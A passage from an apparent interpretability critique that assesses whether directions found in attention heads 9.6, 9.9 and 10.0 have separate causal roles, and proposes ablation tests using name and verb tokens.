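The only evidence for sufficiency is that the thousands of directions kept across the whole model together reproduce its behaviour fairly well, which is little evidence about any one of them. Ahmad and colleagues do not test these directions for separate effects or compare them with random bases of the same subspace. They usefully looked for similar roles in other heads, but the results make a one-to-one match between directions and roles less likely, because both S1 and S7 in head 9.9 seem to detect the start of the sequence, as do both S1 and S5 in head 10.0.

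The published evidence partly meets step 2 and meets none of the other steps. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, writing that their method "does not yet fully elucidate the causal role of each direction", and suggest causal tracing or activation patching as a next step. They intervened on the OV directions for pronouns, which leaves this gap open for head 9.6.

Even if all three labels are right, the head may have only two subfunctions. Distinguishing names from verbs and making names stand out could both be parts of finding a name to copy. S1 is a better candidate for a separate subfunction, since it might keep the head's attention on the first token when there is nothing to copy. If so, removing S1 should change the head's attention in text without names but not its choice between "Mary" and "John". Removing S7 and S28 together should change that choice but not the head's attention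 in text without names. S7's label predicts a high score for words such as "Mark" and "Grant" when they are names and a low score when they are verbs, so these words would be a good test of S7 on new inputs.
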